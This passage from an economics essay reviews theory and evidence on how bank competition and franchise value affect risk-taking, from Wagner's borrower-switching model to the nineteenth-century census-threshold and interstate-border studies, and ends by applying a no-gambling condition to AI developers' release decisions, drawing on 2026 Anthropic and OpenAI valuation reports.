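A bank does not have to accept the risk its borrowers choose, because it can lend to someone else. *Loan market competition and bank risk taking* (Wagner, 2010) shows that this choice of borrowers can reverse Boyd and de Nicoló's result.

Suppose a bank has one loan to make and two possible borrowers. The safer borrower has a 98 percent chance of repaying, which would earn the bank a margin of 5. The riskier one has a 92 percent chance of repaying, which would earn the bank 5.3. The bank earns an average of 4.90 from the safer borrower and 4.88 from the riskier one, so it lends to the safer one.

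Competition then forces the bank to cut both margins by 3. Both borrowers now pay less interest, so they take less risk, and their chances of repaying rise to 99 percent for the safer borrower and 94 percent for the riskier one. But the bank earns an average of 1.98 from the safer borrower and 2.16 from the riskier one, so it switches to the riskier one. Its chance of failure rises from 2 to 6 percent, even though each borrower has become safer.

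The riskier borrower still pays 0.3 more than the safer one, but a default now costs the bank a margin of about 2 instead of 5. Wagner's bank therefore takes on enough extra risk to more than offset its borrowers' safer behaviour. Competition in the loan market then makes banks riskier, as the competition-fragility view holds, provided that the bank can tell which borrowers are riskier and is free to lend to them. A small local bank with few applicants may not have much choice of borrowers, but a large one can move into a riskier industry, lower its lending standards or monitor its borrowers less.

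### How a profitable business can finance a gamble

Some financial firms with valuable businesses took large risks before the 2008 financial crisis, although by Marcus and Keeley's reasoning they should have been very careful. The Swiss bank UBS had a wealth-management business that earned a steady return of more than 30 percent on its capital, yet within two years it built a large portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against borrowers defaulting. It lost over $50 billion in 2008 and needed a rescue. Washington Mutual, a US bank with profitable consumer and small-business operations, lost $22 billion on subprime mortgages. The insurer AIG, one of only three US companies with the highest credit rating, began selling protection on asset-backed securities in 2005 and lost over $100 billion in 2008.

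*Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) uses these cases to motivate a different theory. In most models of franchise value, the size of the gamble is fixed and the bank chooses whether to take it. In this one, a bank has a safe core business that it cannot expand, but it can borrow more to make other investments. Lenders limit how much they lend because the banker could run off with part of the assets. A profitable core business gives the banker more reason to stay, so the bank can borrow more.

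For example, suppose two banks have each borrowed 100 for their core businesses. One will make a certain profit of 25, and the other a profit of 30. Each can borrow more for either of two side investments:

- a safe investment that earns 2 percent;
- a gamble that earns 10 percent nine times out of ten and otherwise loses everything.

The gamble loses 1 percent on average. The new lenders have first claim on the bank's assets, so they charge no interest here, and neither do the original lenders. The banker could run off with 20 percent of the assets, so lenders make sure the bank's expected profit is at least that much.

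| | Core profit of 25 | Core profit of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can borrow for the safe investment | 28 | 56 |
| Total profit with the safe investment | 25.6 | 31.1 |
| Most it can borrow for the gamble | 24 | 64 |
| Average total profit with the gamble | 24.8 | 32.7 |
| Choice | Safe | Gamble |

The less profitable bank cannot borrow enough to push any of the loss onto its lenders. If it lost all 24, its core profit would cover the loss, so its owners would bear it. The more profitable bank can borrow 64. If the gamble fails, it has 130 left from its core business, pays the new lenders their 64, and leaves the original lenders with 66 of the 100 they are owed.

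Franchise value still has its usual effect, which we can see by holding borrowing fixed. If both banks borrowed 40, the one with a core profit of 25 would gamble, because it would average 26.1 with the gamble and 25.8 without it. The one with a core profit of 30 would not, because it would average 30.6 with the gamble and 30.8 without it. A more profitable core business therefore raises the smallest gamble worth taking, but it raises the largest gamble the bank can fund by more.

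This danger is greater when lenders allow banks to borrow more against a given profit. It is also greater when new lenders can get priority over old ones, as they do in the repo market, where banks borrow against securities that the lender can keep. Martynova and colleagues also find that a bank may work harder at its core business because the extra profit lets it gamble on a larger scale. A well-run core business therefore doesn't show that the rest of the bank is safe.

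The three failures don't prove that this happened, because the managers may have thought their investments were safe. Martynova and colleagues reply that mortgage originators knew of the risks and that market prices at least partly reflected them. But UBS and AIG were exposed to securities several steps removed from the original mortgages, so they may have known less than the originators did. Whatever the managers believed, the cases show that a valuable business isn't enough to prevent a disastrous gamble.

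### Banks that expect a rescue

The larger a bank's franchise, the more its owners can lose. But governments are also more likely to rescue a large bank, because its failure would do more damage to everyone else. Suppose a large bank's franchise is worth 30, and its owners think they would have an 80 percent chance of keeping it after a failure. If the bank failed, they would expect to lose 6 on average. The owners of a smaller bank with a franchise worth 10 and no hope of rescue would lose all 10, so they have more reason to be careful.

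A rescue can encourage risk even if the owners lose everything. AIG's losses wiped out its shareholders' equity, but the bailout protected others who had dealt with the company. Lenders who expect such protection have little reason to charge a risky bank more or to refuse it money. Martynova and colleagues give this as one reason for assuming that the original lenders' interest rate doesn't depend on risk. Removing the owners after a failure, as Suarez proposes, therefore doesn't stop lenders from financing the bank's risk-taking.

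*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, which used data from 1996 to 2006, found that savings banks took less credit risk after they lost their government guarantees. The guarantees could in principle have made these banks more careful, because cheaper borrowing adds to the profits a bank would lose by failing. But after losing them, the banks dropped some of their riskier borrowers, tightened their standards for new ones and made smaller loans. Credit risk fell most at the banks whose guarantees had been worth the most, so a general change in lending is a less likely explanation. These guarantees were public commitments, however, and a large bank that only hopes for a rescue may behave less recklessly than one that has been promised it.

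### When the franchise can walk out of the door

Drechsler and colleagues describe deposit runs in which losing its franchise causes a bank to fail, the reverse of the causal order discussed so far.

To value a deposit franchise, let y be the long-term market rate, β the fraction of the market rate that the bank passes on to depositors, c the yearly cost of serving them, and δ the share of deposits that leave each year in normal times. Each dollar of deposits then adds to the franchise

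[(1 − β)y − c] / (y + δ)

With β at 0.4, c at 1.2 percent and δ at 10 percent, this is 8.6 cents when the market rate is 4 percent. When the market rate is 1.5 percent, it is minus 2.6 cents, because the savings on interest don't cover the cost of branches and staff. The bank's long-term loans and bonds instead lose value when rates rise, so the gains and losses can offset each other as long as the depositors stay.

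Suppose rates have risen to 4 percent, and a bank with deposits of 100 holds assets that are now worth only 94. Its deposit franchise is worth 8.6, so the bank is still solvent by 2.6. Then suppose half of its deposits are above the insurance limit, and those depositors leave. The bank sells assets worth 50 to pay them and takes no further loss on the assets, but it loses half of its franchise. The remaining 4.3 no longer covers the gap of 6 between its assets and its deposits, so the bank is insolvent by 1.7.

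Each uninsured depositor is therefore better off staying if the others stay and leaving if they leave. In older theories of bank runs, the damage comes from the bank having to sell loans quickly at a loss. Regulators responded by requiring banks to hold assets that are easy to sell, but this doesn't help when the bank is losing the profit on the deposits themselves. The bank could try to sell its franchise, but nobody would pay much for customers who are already leaving.

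Drechsler and colleagues apply this to the US regional bank crisis of 2023. The Federal Reserve had raised short-term rates by nearly 5 percentage points in a year, which by their calculation implied a loss of $1.7 trillion on banks' long-term assets, compared with total bank equity of $2.2 trillion. Yet bank shares held up until Silicon Valley Bank failed in March. They estimate that the average deposit franchise had grown from about zero in 2021 to 11 percent of assets, roughly offsetting an 8 percent fall in the value of the assets.

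About half of the average bank's deposit franchise came from uninsured depositors, but most banks had enough capital to survive losing that half. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic did not. Each had many uninsured depositors who accepted low interest rates, so each could lose a large franchise at once if those depositors left. Citigroup also had many uninsured deposits, but it paid close to the market rate on them, so it would have lost little franchise value if they left.

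The paper estimates that fewer than 1 percent of banks were vulnerable to such a run. Jiang and co-authors put the share at one third if regulators did nothing, mainly because their estimate gave less weight to the franchise value of insured deposits. The lower estimate depends on insured depositors keeping their money in the bank, and some researchers think insured depositors can run too.

Holding short-term assets protects a bank when rates rise, because those assets barely lose value, but not when rates fall, because its deposit franchise then shrinks and nothing offsets the loss. To be safe in both cases, a bank needs enough capital to survive losing the franchise value of its uninsured deposits. In the most extreme interest-rate scenario, the capital needed per dollar of deposits is the uninsured share multiplied by one minus the β of uninsured deposits. For a bank with half its deposits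 uninsured and a β of 0.4, that is 30 cents, though milder scenarios require less. By this formula, a bank needs more capital when its uninsured deposits are more profitable.

### Which conditions could hold outside banking

Each result needs particular conditions, and an industry that lacks them may behave quite differently.

| Result | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Competition makes banks safer (Boyd and de Nicoló) | Borrowers choose their own risk, pay only if they succeed, and default together. Competition lowers what they pay. |
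| Failure is least likely at a moderate level of competition (Martinez-Miera and Repullo) | Borrowers respond to the loan rate, their defaults are partly linked, and the bank relies on interest to cover its losses. |
| Loan competition makes banks riskier (Wagner) | The bank can recognise riskier borrowers and switch to them. |
| Profit finances gambling (Martynova and colleagues) | The bank can borrow against its profits and expand a risky sideline, and its existing lenders cannot raise their price in response. |
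| A franchise causes a run (Drechsler and colleagues) | Valuable customers can withdraw their money at once, and the bank's other assets and capital cannot absorb the loss. |

Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism probably doesn't extend to companies that sell a product for a fixed price. A higher loan rate encourages borrowers to take risks because a borrower who fails doesn't pay it. A business that buys access to an AI model usually owes the same amount whether or not its plans succeed, so a higher price doesn't make failure more attractive unless the bill is large enough to threaten the business with bankruptcy. The margin effect seems more likely to apply outside banking, since any company with thin profits has less money to cover losses in a bad year.

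Other companies can also use a profitable business to finance a dangerous one. But in Martynova and colleagues' model, the gamble is worth taking because lenders bear part of the loss. A company that funds its risky projects with its own profits or by selling new shares has no lenders to share the loss, so it would face the same temptation only if some other group did.

Many companies depend on customers who could leave, and Drechsler and colleagues compare a deposit franchise to such a customer base. But a bank's depositors can also withdraw the money that paid for its assets. Other companies lose only future business when customers leave, so they can still fail, but it usually takes longer than a few days.

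## What do the data show about bank competition and risk?

Researchers who study bank competition and risk are testing three separate claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another:

- Competition lowers banks' franchise value.
- A bank with a lower franchise value takes more risk.
- Competition makes the banking system as a whole more fragile.

All three are hard to test. Nobody can observe franchise value directly, and banks don't face more or less competition at random. For example, a state might let in outside banks because its own banks are in trouble. Its original banks would then look risky after the change even if competition had done them no harm.

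### Franchise value and risk at listed banks

Keeley tested his explanation for the failures of the 1980s with data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks). He measured franchise value with a version of Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value. Most loans have no market price, so he estimated the market value of a bank's assets by adding the market value of its shares to the book value of its debts. If a bank has assets of 100 on its books, debts of 92 and shares worth 13, its q is 1.05. The extra 0.05 reflects what investors will pay for profits that are not yet on the balance sheet.

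*Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) reports Keeley's finding that measures of risk at US banks rose as the banks' franchise values declined. This fits the second claim, but q is a flawed measure of franchise value. *Banking market structure and financial stability* (Gan, 2004) points out that q also includes the value of underpriced deposit insurance, which is worth most to reckless banks. A q of 1.05 could therefore reflect a good business, a large subsidy or some of each, which should make the restraining effect of a franchise harder to detect.

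Other problems could make franchise value appear to affect risk-taking when it does not. Bad loans reduce a bank's earnings and share price, so a bank with many of them will tend to have a low q whatever its reasons for making the loans. Share prices also tend to become more volatile after they fall, so a low q may go with high volatility even if the bank has not changed its behaviour.

Studies after Keeley's had mixed results. Gan reports that Demsetz and co-authors (1996) also found that banks with higher franchise values took less risk. Galloway and co-authors (1997) and Saunders and Wilson (1996) found that the result depended on the years they studied. Gorton and Rosen (1995) found that the choices of well-capitalised banks did not fit the theory.

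Furlong and Kwan suggest why the years might matter. They studied 626 listed bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003 and measured franchise value by dividing the market value of each bank's equity by its book value. Because risk can itself affect a bank's market value, they first predicted this ratio from each bank's operating efficiency and its mix of loans, deposits and fee income, then checked whether banks with higher predicted ratios took less risk.

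Over the whole period, banks with higher predicted franchise values held more capital and had fewer overdue loans, and their share prices moved less for reasons specific to the bank. But when Furlong and Kwan repeated the analysis for each quarter separately, they found that most of this effect came from the years before about 1995. After that, a higher predicted franchise value no longer went with more capital at large banks, and its link with overdue loans largely disappeared at banks of every size. Franchise values were much higher by then than in the late 1980s, so on a simple reading of the theory the restraint should have become stronger.

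Furlong and Kwan attribute this to banks having built up much more capital in the early 1990s. A bank with plenty of capital is unlikely to fail, so a little more caution does almost nothing to protect its franchise. A 1991 law had also required the FDIC to intervene earlier at weak banks and to charge riskier banks higher premiums, and lenders whose money was uninsured had become more sensitive to risk. If this is right, a franchise restrains a bank most when the bank is close enough to failure for its choices to affect whether it survives, and when little else limits its risk-taking.

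Their method has its own weaknesses. They left out insolvent banks and those whose shares were worth less than a tenth of book equity, the banks with the most reason to gamble. Operating efficiency was also the most consistent influence on franchise value in their data, so good management alone may give a bank both a high market value and few bad loans, whether or not it fears losing its franchise.

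### Texas thrifts after the property collapse

Gan tested the first two claims in turn, without using q. She studied Texas thrifts, which were hit by a collapse in oil prices in 1986 and by a change in federal tax law that made property a less attractive investment. House prices in Houston fell by more than 30 percent between 1984 and 1987. Thrifts mostly lent for homes, so this fall, which they had not caused, wiped out their current profits.

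Using data from 1984, before the collapse, she first compared thrifts' return on assets, her stand-in for franchise value, with the number of thrifts in their town. Thrifts with more local rivals earned lower returns. Her estimate for urban thrifts implies that going from one thrift in a town to three lowered the return on assets by about 1.2 percentage points. But the number of rivals and all her other variables together explained only 6 percent of the variation in urban thrifts' returns.

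She then looked at what thrifts did when the collapse came, using two signs of risk-taking that managers could control. The first was the share of assets that a thrift invested directly in property. A small direct investment could go with a much larger gamble, because a thrift might put a token $1,000 into a partnership with a developer and then lend the partnership the money for land and construction, with nothing due until the project was finished. The second was the share of funding from brokered deposits, which brokers collected from savers around the country and placed with institutions that paid well. A thrift that paid high rates for this money had to find investments with high returns.

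| Average share of assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Rest of US, 1984 | Rest of US, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct investment in property | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% |

The averages don't show how Texas thrifts diverged after 1984. Those with higher predicted franchise values were more likely to cut their risk, while those with lower ones were more likely to increase it, as we would expect from the models of Marcus and Suarez. Among urban thrifts that survived to 1987, those with a predicted return on assets half a percentage point higher were about 16 percentage points less likely to have increased their direct investment in property. The results for brokered deposits were similar but weaker. Gan found no such pattern in rural areas, where the property collapse seems to have done little damage.

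This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because thrifts with different franchise values responded differently to the same outside event. It also shows that the effect can be limited. Gan found no statistically reliable relationship between franchise value and the level of risk, only a change in that relationship during the crisis. Franchise value was also a poor predictor of which thrifts failed. She thinks this was probably because regulators let some insolvent thrifts stay open.

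Large thrifts were a partial exception. Five of the 14 with assets over $1 billion failed (36 percent), compared with 10 percent of the whole sample. Among these 14, higher franchise value was associated with more risk when Gan counted failure as the highest level of risk. Large thrifts may have expected a rescue, but 14 are too few to tell.

Texas thrifts could also take risks unusually easily, because state law gave them wide freedom to invest and supervision was weak. When the federal regulator moved its district office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, it lost a quarter of the office's staff, and by one account most thrifts had no examination at all between 1983 and 1985. The Texas evidence, like the fading effect that Furlong and Kwan describe, suggests that differences in franchise value show up most clearly when supervisors are not already limiting everyone's risk.

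### Towns above and below 6,000 people

A nineteenth-century rule created something close to an ideal experiment on bank competition. Founders of a national bank had to raise a minimum amount of capital, which depended on the town's population at the last census. The minimum was twice as high in towns with more than 6,000 people. When a new census showed that a town had crossed this threshold, opening a new bank there became much harder, but the higher minimum didn't apply to banks already open.

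*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) compares existing banks in towns that ended up just above the line with those in towns that stayed just below it. A town of 6,100 people is probably much like a town of 5,900, and the towns near the line did look alike on the characteristics the researchers could check. If banks on the two sides behaved differently, it was probably because one group had less to fear from new competitors.

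The study covers the balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904 and uses the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. The United States then had no central bank or deposit insurance, and banks could not expect bailouts. Banks generally operated from a single office, so each town was a separate market.

| In the ten years after a census | Towns just above the line, compared with towns just below |
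|---|---|
| New national banks | 0.25 to 0.3 fewer per town |
| Growth of existing banks' lending | 13 to 15 percentage points lower |
| Share of existing banks that failed | About 5 percentage points lower |

One fewer bank for every three or four towns is a large difference, because most of these towns had only one or two banks. The effect on lending is about half of the average growth of 27 percent. The effect on failure is larger than the overall failure rate, which was 4 percent. If each side of the line had the same number of banks, roughly 1.5 percent of the protected banks failed, compared with 6.5 percent of the others. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because so few banks failed, but protected banks seem to have been considerably safer.

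Protected banks also had more equity relative to their assets. This is weaker evidence of caution, since a bank that lends less will have a higher ratio even if its owners add no money. But protected banks also held less property seized from borrowers who defaulted, which suggests that they had chosen their borrowers more carefully.

There was no deposit insurance, so depositors could lose their savings if a bank failed. Banks facing more competition still took more risk, so deposit insurance cannot explain these results.

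Carlson and colleagues consider their findings consistent with Keeley's theory, but the study does not establish that franchise value was the reason. They also found signs that banks expanded their lending to keep newcomers out. Lending growth slowed in towns above the line as soon as the census appeared, before new banks would have had time to open elsewhere. The difference also appeared in towns where the number of banks didn't change all decade. Banks in unprotected towns may therefore have made worse loans because they were rushing to secure their market, not because they had less to lose. Competition made them riskier in either case, but if they were rushing to secure their market, they took the risk to protect their franchise.

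In the protected towns above the line, banks were less likely to fail, but people found it harder to borrow. Ten years after a census, these towns had lower farm output and fewer farms per person. Between 1880 and 1900, they also had less capital invested in manufacturing per person.

### Banks near and far from a newly opened border

For most of the twentieth century, US states did not let banks from other states set up subsidiaries within their borders. They gradually lifted these bans from 1982. California, for example, admitted banks from Alaska, Arizona, Oregon, Texas, Utah and Washington in 1987, from Idaho in 1988, and from Nevada and New Mexico in 1989. A federal law effectively ended the remaining bans in 1995.

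Earlier researchers usually compared states before and after they first let in outside banks. Other changes in a state at the same time could distort that comparison, so *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) compares banks in the same state and the same year. It uses the tendency of banks to expand into places near their headquarters. When California opened its border to Arizona banks, a bank in southern California faced a greater threat of competition than one in the north.

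The measure of a bank's exposure adds up, for every state whose banks could enter, 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the distance in miles to that state's capital. A capital 100 miles away adds 0.22 and one 800 miles away adds 0.15. For a bank holding company with several subsidiaries, the measure is an average of their totals that gives more weight to larger subsidiaries. The sample consisted of 446 listed holding companies from 1987 to 1995.

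A holding company at the 75th percentile of exposure faced a little over twice as much potential competition, by this measure, as one at the 25th. Jiang and colleagues estimate that moving from the lower level to the higher one had these effects:

- The volatility of the company's share price rose by 48 percent.
- Its average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days rose by a similar amount.
- Its annual profit fell by 0.5 percent of assets.
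- Its franchise value fell by 44 percent.

Banks facing more competition also earned more of their income from activities other than lending, such as trading and underwriting, and were more likely to lend to companies that had never borrowed from them. A bank usually knows less about a new borrower, so this is one way competition could make its loans riskier.

An open border also lets a bank expand into other states, which could have affected its risk too. But the results were much the same for banks that made no acquisitions during the period, and for small banks, which were less likely to expand. They also held when Jiang and colleagues extended the sample to 2006. States with riskier banking systems did not open their borders earlier or later than others, which makes it less likely that risk drove deregulation.

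We should be careful with the sizes of these effects, especially the last. Jiang and colleagues describe their measure of franchise value as the ratio of the market value of assets to their book value. If they calculated it as Keeley did, it could hardly fall by 44 percent, because a typical bank's debts alone would keep it above about 0.9. The direction of the effect is more believable, especially because profits also fell.

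The study also measures risk mainly by share prices rather than failures, so Gan's warning about volatility applies. If competition reduced a bank's profits and its share price fell, the shares might have become more volatile even if the bank kept making the same loans. The changes in lending and income suggest that banks did behave differently, but they don't show how much of the extra volatility came from this. Unlike Gan's study, this one doesn't separate the two steps of the theory. It shows that competition reduced franchise value and raised risk at the same banks, which is what we would expect if lower franchise value caused the higher risk, but competition could also have caused each independently.

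### Evidence that competition makes banks safer

Boyd and colleagues, who developed the competition-stability view, also tested it and got the opposite result. They used two samples. The first was about 2,500 small banks in rural US counties in June 2003. They chose banks that operated in only one local market so they could match each bank with the competition it faced. The second covered about 2,700 banks in 134 countries from 1993 to 2004, leaving out the United States, western Europe and Japan.

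They measured competition by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the banks' market shares in percent. Four banks of equal size give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The average rural county had an index of 2,856, and 32 of the markets were monopolies.

To measure risk they used the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) / standard deviation of the return on assets

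The Z-score measures how many standard deviations a bank's profits would have to fall below their average to wipe out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank. If a bank has an average return on assets of 1 percent, equity equal to 8 percent of assets, and a standard deviation of returns of 0.5 percentage points, its Z-score is 18.

In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets had lower Z-scores. In the international sample, a one-standard-deviation increase in the HHI went with a fall of 3.48 in the Z-score, or about 8 percent of the average. Z-scores were lower there mainly because banks in concentrated markets held less capital. In the US counties, these banks held about as much capital as others, but their profits were more volatile.

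Boyd and colleagues agree with their opponents that banks in more concentrated markets make more money. They found this in both of their samples, which supports the first of the three claims. But they dispute that the extra profit makes a bank safer. If they are right, the banks with the most franchise value were also the most likely to fail.

Their weak point is that nothing outside the banks changed how concentrated the markets were. Monopolies were more common in small farming counties, for example, where a bad harvest could hurt many borrowers at once. Boyd and colleagues controlled for market size, unemployment and the share of the population living on farms, but could not control for everything. They also used other variables to predict concentration, trying to isolate the part unrelated to bank risk. This left their results largely unchanged, but in most cases a statistical test rejected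 the assumptions that the method needs.

The international sample also treats each country as a single market, even though a borrower in one city may have no use for a bank in another. The US sample comes from a calm and profitable period. The average Z-score was about 36, so the typical bank was far from failure, and differences in profit variability may be a poor guide to how banks would fare in a crisis.

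### How the choice of measure affects the answer

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things under the names "competition" and "risk". A market with few banks can still be competitive if others could easily enter. In the nineteenth-century towns, banks changed their lending when the threat of entry changed, even where the number of banks did not. Competition can also increase concentration by driving out weaker banks. Jiang and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Jayaratne and Strahan, which found that US banking became more concentrated after states removed barriers to competition. A researcher using the HHI to measure competition would have concluded that it fell.

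Jiang and colleagues found no reliable effect of competition on risk in their sample when they measured competition by concentration or by whether a state had begun to let in outside banks. They found large effects only when they compared banks in the same state and year.

Another common measure is the Lerner index, the gap between a bank's price and its marginal cost, divided by the price. If a loan brings in 8 and costs the bank 6, the index is 0.25. A higher index is meant to show more market power. But banks don't report their marginal costs, so researchers have to estimate them. Banks charge risky borrowers more, and if the cost estimate leaves out expected defaults, a bank that is only charging for risk will seem to have market power.

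Measures of risk can mislead in similar ways:

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | How far profits could fall before equity runs out | Higher profits raise it even if the bank's loans are just as risky |
| Bad loans | Losses from past lending | They take years to appear, and managers can delay reporting them |
| Share-price volatility | Investors' view of future risk | It can rise because the price has fallen, and exists only for listed banks |
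| Failures | Whether the bank actually survived | They are rare, and regulators may keep insolvent banks open |

Higher profit margins raise both the Lerner index and the Z-score, so a study that uses both can find that market power goes with safety even if no bank has become more careful. Suppose the bank with a Z-score of 18 gains market power and earns another 1 percent on its assets every year, while its loans stay the same. Its Lerner index rises, and its Z-score rises from 18 to 20. The bank is safer because profits absorb losses, but this is the margin effect that Martinez-Miera and Repullo describe, not a change in the bank's willingness to gamble. The same arithmetic makes the results of Boyd and colleagues more striking, because their banks in concentrated markets had lower Z-scores despite higher profits.

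Measuring risk by bad loans can lead to yet another conclusion. Jayaratne and Strahan found that banks' loan losses fell after states relaxed their restrictions on branching. According to Furlong and Kwan, Jayaratne and Strahan thought this happened because more efficient banks had grown at the expense of less efficient ones. That shift would make banks safer on average, but it would reveal little about how a bank behaves when its own franchise is under threat. Opening a state to new branches also lets a bank spread its loans over a wider area, which can reduce its risk while competition increases it. A study that relies only on the date of the reform will measure the combined effect.

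These problems weaken some of the evidence more than the rest. The nineteenth-century study has the clearest source of competition and counts actual failures. Jiang and colleagues can rule out anything that affected a whole state at once as an explanation for their results. Both studies find that more competition made individual banks riskier, and I would give them more weight than comparisons based on concentration. However, both cover only the United States, and the nineteenth-century study covers only small towns.

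### From single banks to the whole system

Competition can make each bank more likely to fail without making a banking crisis more likely. Many small banks can fail at different times without much harm to anyone but their own customers, while a few large banks that have made the same mistake can bring down a financial system. To test the third claim, researchers need to look at whether banks get into trouble at the same time.

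Jiang and colleagues measured risk in two ways, both based on share prices. The first was how far a bank's shares fell on the stock market's worst days. The second was how much riskier the financial system became when the bank was in distress. Both measures rose by roughly one standard deviation from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to competition. This is some evidence that competition increases risk, but it comes from investors' reactions, not from crises.

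Comparisons between countries tend to suggest the opposite. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2004), cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that systemic banking crises were more likely in countries that made it harder for new banks to enter. But governments that restrict entry may also supervise banks badly or direct their lending, and these causes are hard to separate in comparisons between countries. An earlier study by Barth and co-authors, cited by Gan, found no strong link between how concentrated a country's banking system was and its chance of a crisis.

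Competition seems to have helped during the Great Depression. Carlson and colleagues describe work by Carlson and Mitchener (2009) on local banks that faced a large, diversified newcomer in the 1930s. The local banks either became more efficient, which made them more likely to survive a severe shock, or left the market. The type of competitor may have mattered. A well-diversified bank can replace weak ones without taking on their risks, whereas a new bank in a small nineteenth-century town depended on the same farms and shops as its competitor.

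In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) statistically combined 598 estimates from 31 studies in this literature. On average, the estimates showed little relationship between competition and stability, even after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour striking results. The results depended systematically on how each study measured competition and stability.

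An average close to zero could mean that competition hardly matters, or that it makes banks safer in some markets and riskier in others, as in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model. The average is also only as reliable as the studies behind it, many of which used measures that do not isolate competition. It does not include the studies of the 6,000-person rule and of distance from newly opened states, which came out later.

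## What is an AI developer's franchise worth, and how long might it last?

The no-gambling condition compares what a bank gains from a year of gambling with the franchise value it can expect to lose. We can write a similar condition for a developer that could release a new model now or spend another three months making it safer. It holds back if

G < p·f·V

- G, the gain from rushing, is the immediate profit from releasing now instead of after more safety work.
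- p is the added probability of serious harm from releasing now.
- f, the forfeiture share, is the share of its franchise value that the developer loses if its product causes serious harm.
- V is its franchise value.

This is a simplification made for this comparison. Each part has a counterpart in banking:

| | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from taking the risk | Extra profit from gambling for a year, π_G − π_P | G |
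| Chance that it goes wrong | Probability that the gamble fails, 1 − θ | p |
| What happens then | The regulator closes the bank, and its owners lose the whole franchise | The owners lose a share f of the franchise |
| What the owners have at stake | Discounted franchise value, δV_P | V |

Suppose V is 1,000, f is 0.2, and waiting would cost the developer 4 in profit. The developer waits if rushing would add more than 2 percentage points to the probability of serious harm. If f were 0.02, the threshold would be 20 points. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, f is always 1. But nobody automatically closes an AI developer after serious harm, so its f depends on how customers, courts and governments react.

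The condition takes V as given, as Marcus and Keeley did for banks, and leaves out any business the developer loses to faster rivals while it waits. It also assumes that the people in charge care only about V. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company controlled by its seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The founders also have a great deal to lose, since each planned to keep shares worth more than $17 billion, according to WOKV's *What to know before Anthropic goes public*.

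### What investors are paying

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) describes it as the first major frontier developer to do so. At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes securities such as stock options. The shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, then reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. CNA put the company's value that day at about $1.63 trillion, which seems to be an undiluted figure, comparable to the $1.1 trillion.

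OpenAI is still private. It announced in June that it had filed for a listing, as ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026) reported, but it later delayed its plans and may now list in 2027. Its latest valuation, $1.25 trillion, is less certain than Anthropic's because it rests on unnamed sources. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* cites them as saying that the company raised about $11 billion in early November, the first part of a larger round. OpenAI declined to comment. It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to the same article, or $1.5 trillion, according to two unnamed investors cited in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. In March it had raised money at a valuation of $852 billion.

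A company's market value also includes cash, which isn't part of its franchise value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale, which raised roughly another $105 billion. Subtracting both from the fully diluted valuation leaves a V of about $1.3 trillion at the offering price.

### Profits that have not arrived yet

The prudent bank in the earlier example had a franchise worth ten times its yearly profit. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin as 11 percent. At that rate it would make about $7.5 billion a year, so its franchise is worth more than 170 times its yearly profit.

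With the bank's discount factor of 0.9, a steady $7.5 billion a year would be worth $75 billion, or about 6 percent of V. To be worth $1.3 trillion, Anthropic would have to make a profit of $130 billion every year, which at its present margin would require yearly revenue of nearly $1.2 trillion. Investors are therefore paying almost entirely for growth that has not happened yet.

Anthropic's growth so far makes this less absurd than it sounds. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. By its own adjusted measure, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, after a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). WOKV reported a net loss of $80.7 billion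 for the same half-year and took it as a sign of heavy spending, but Mowshowitz attributes it to an accounting rule. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, it had to revalue notes that were due to become shares. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, would not say when it might make a profit.

Estimates of V also change quickly. Anthropic's share price rose 65 percent between its low on 25 November and its high on 3 December. A developer's caution depends on what its leaders think V is, and they may disagree with the market. They see less to lose than investors do if they think the shares are overpriced, and more if they have higher hopes for the technology. Taylor said "We're in a bubble" in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*, though he expects AI to create real economic value.

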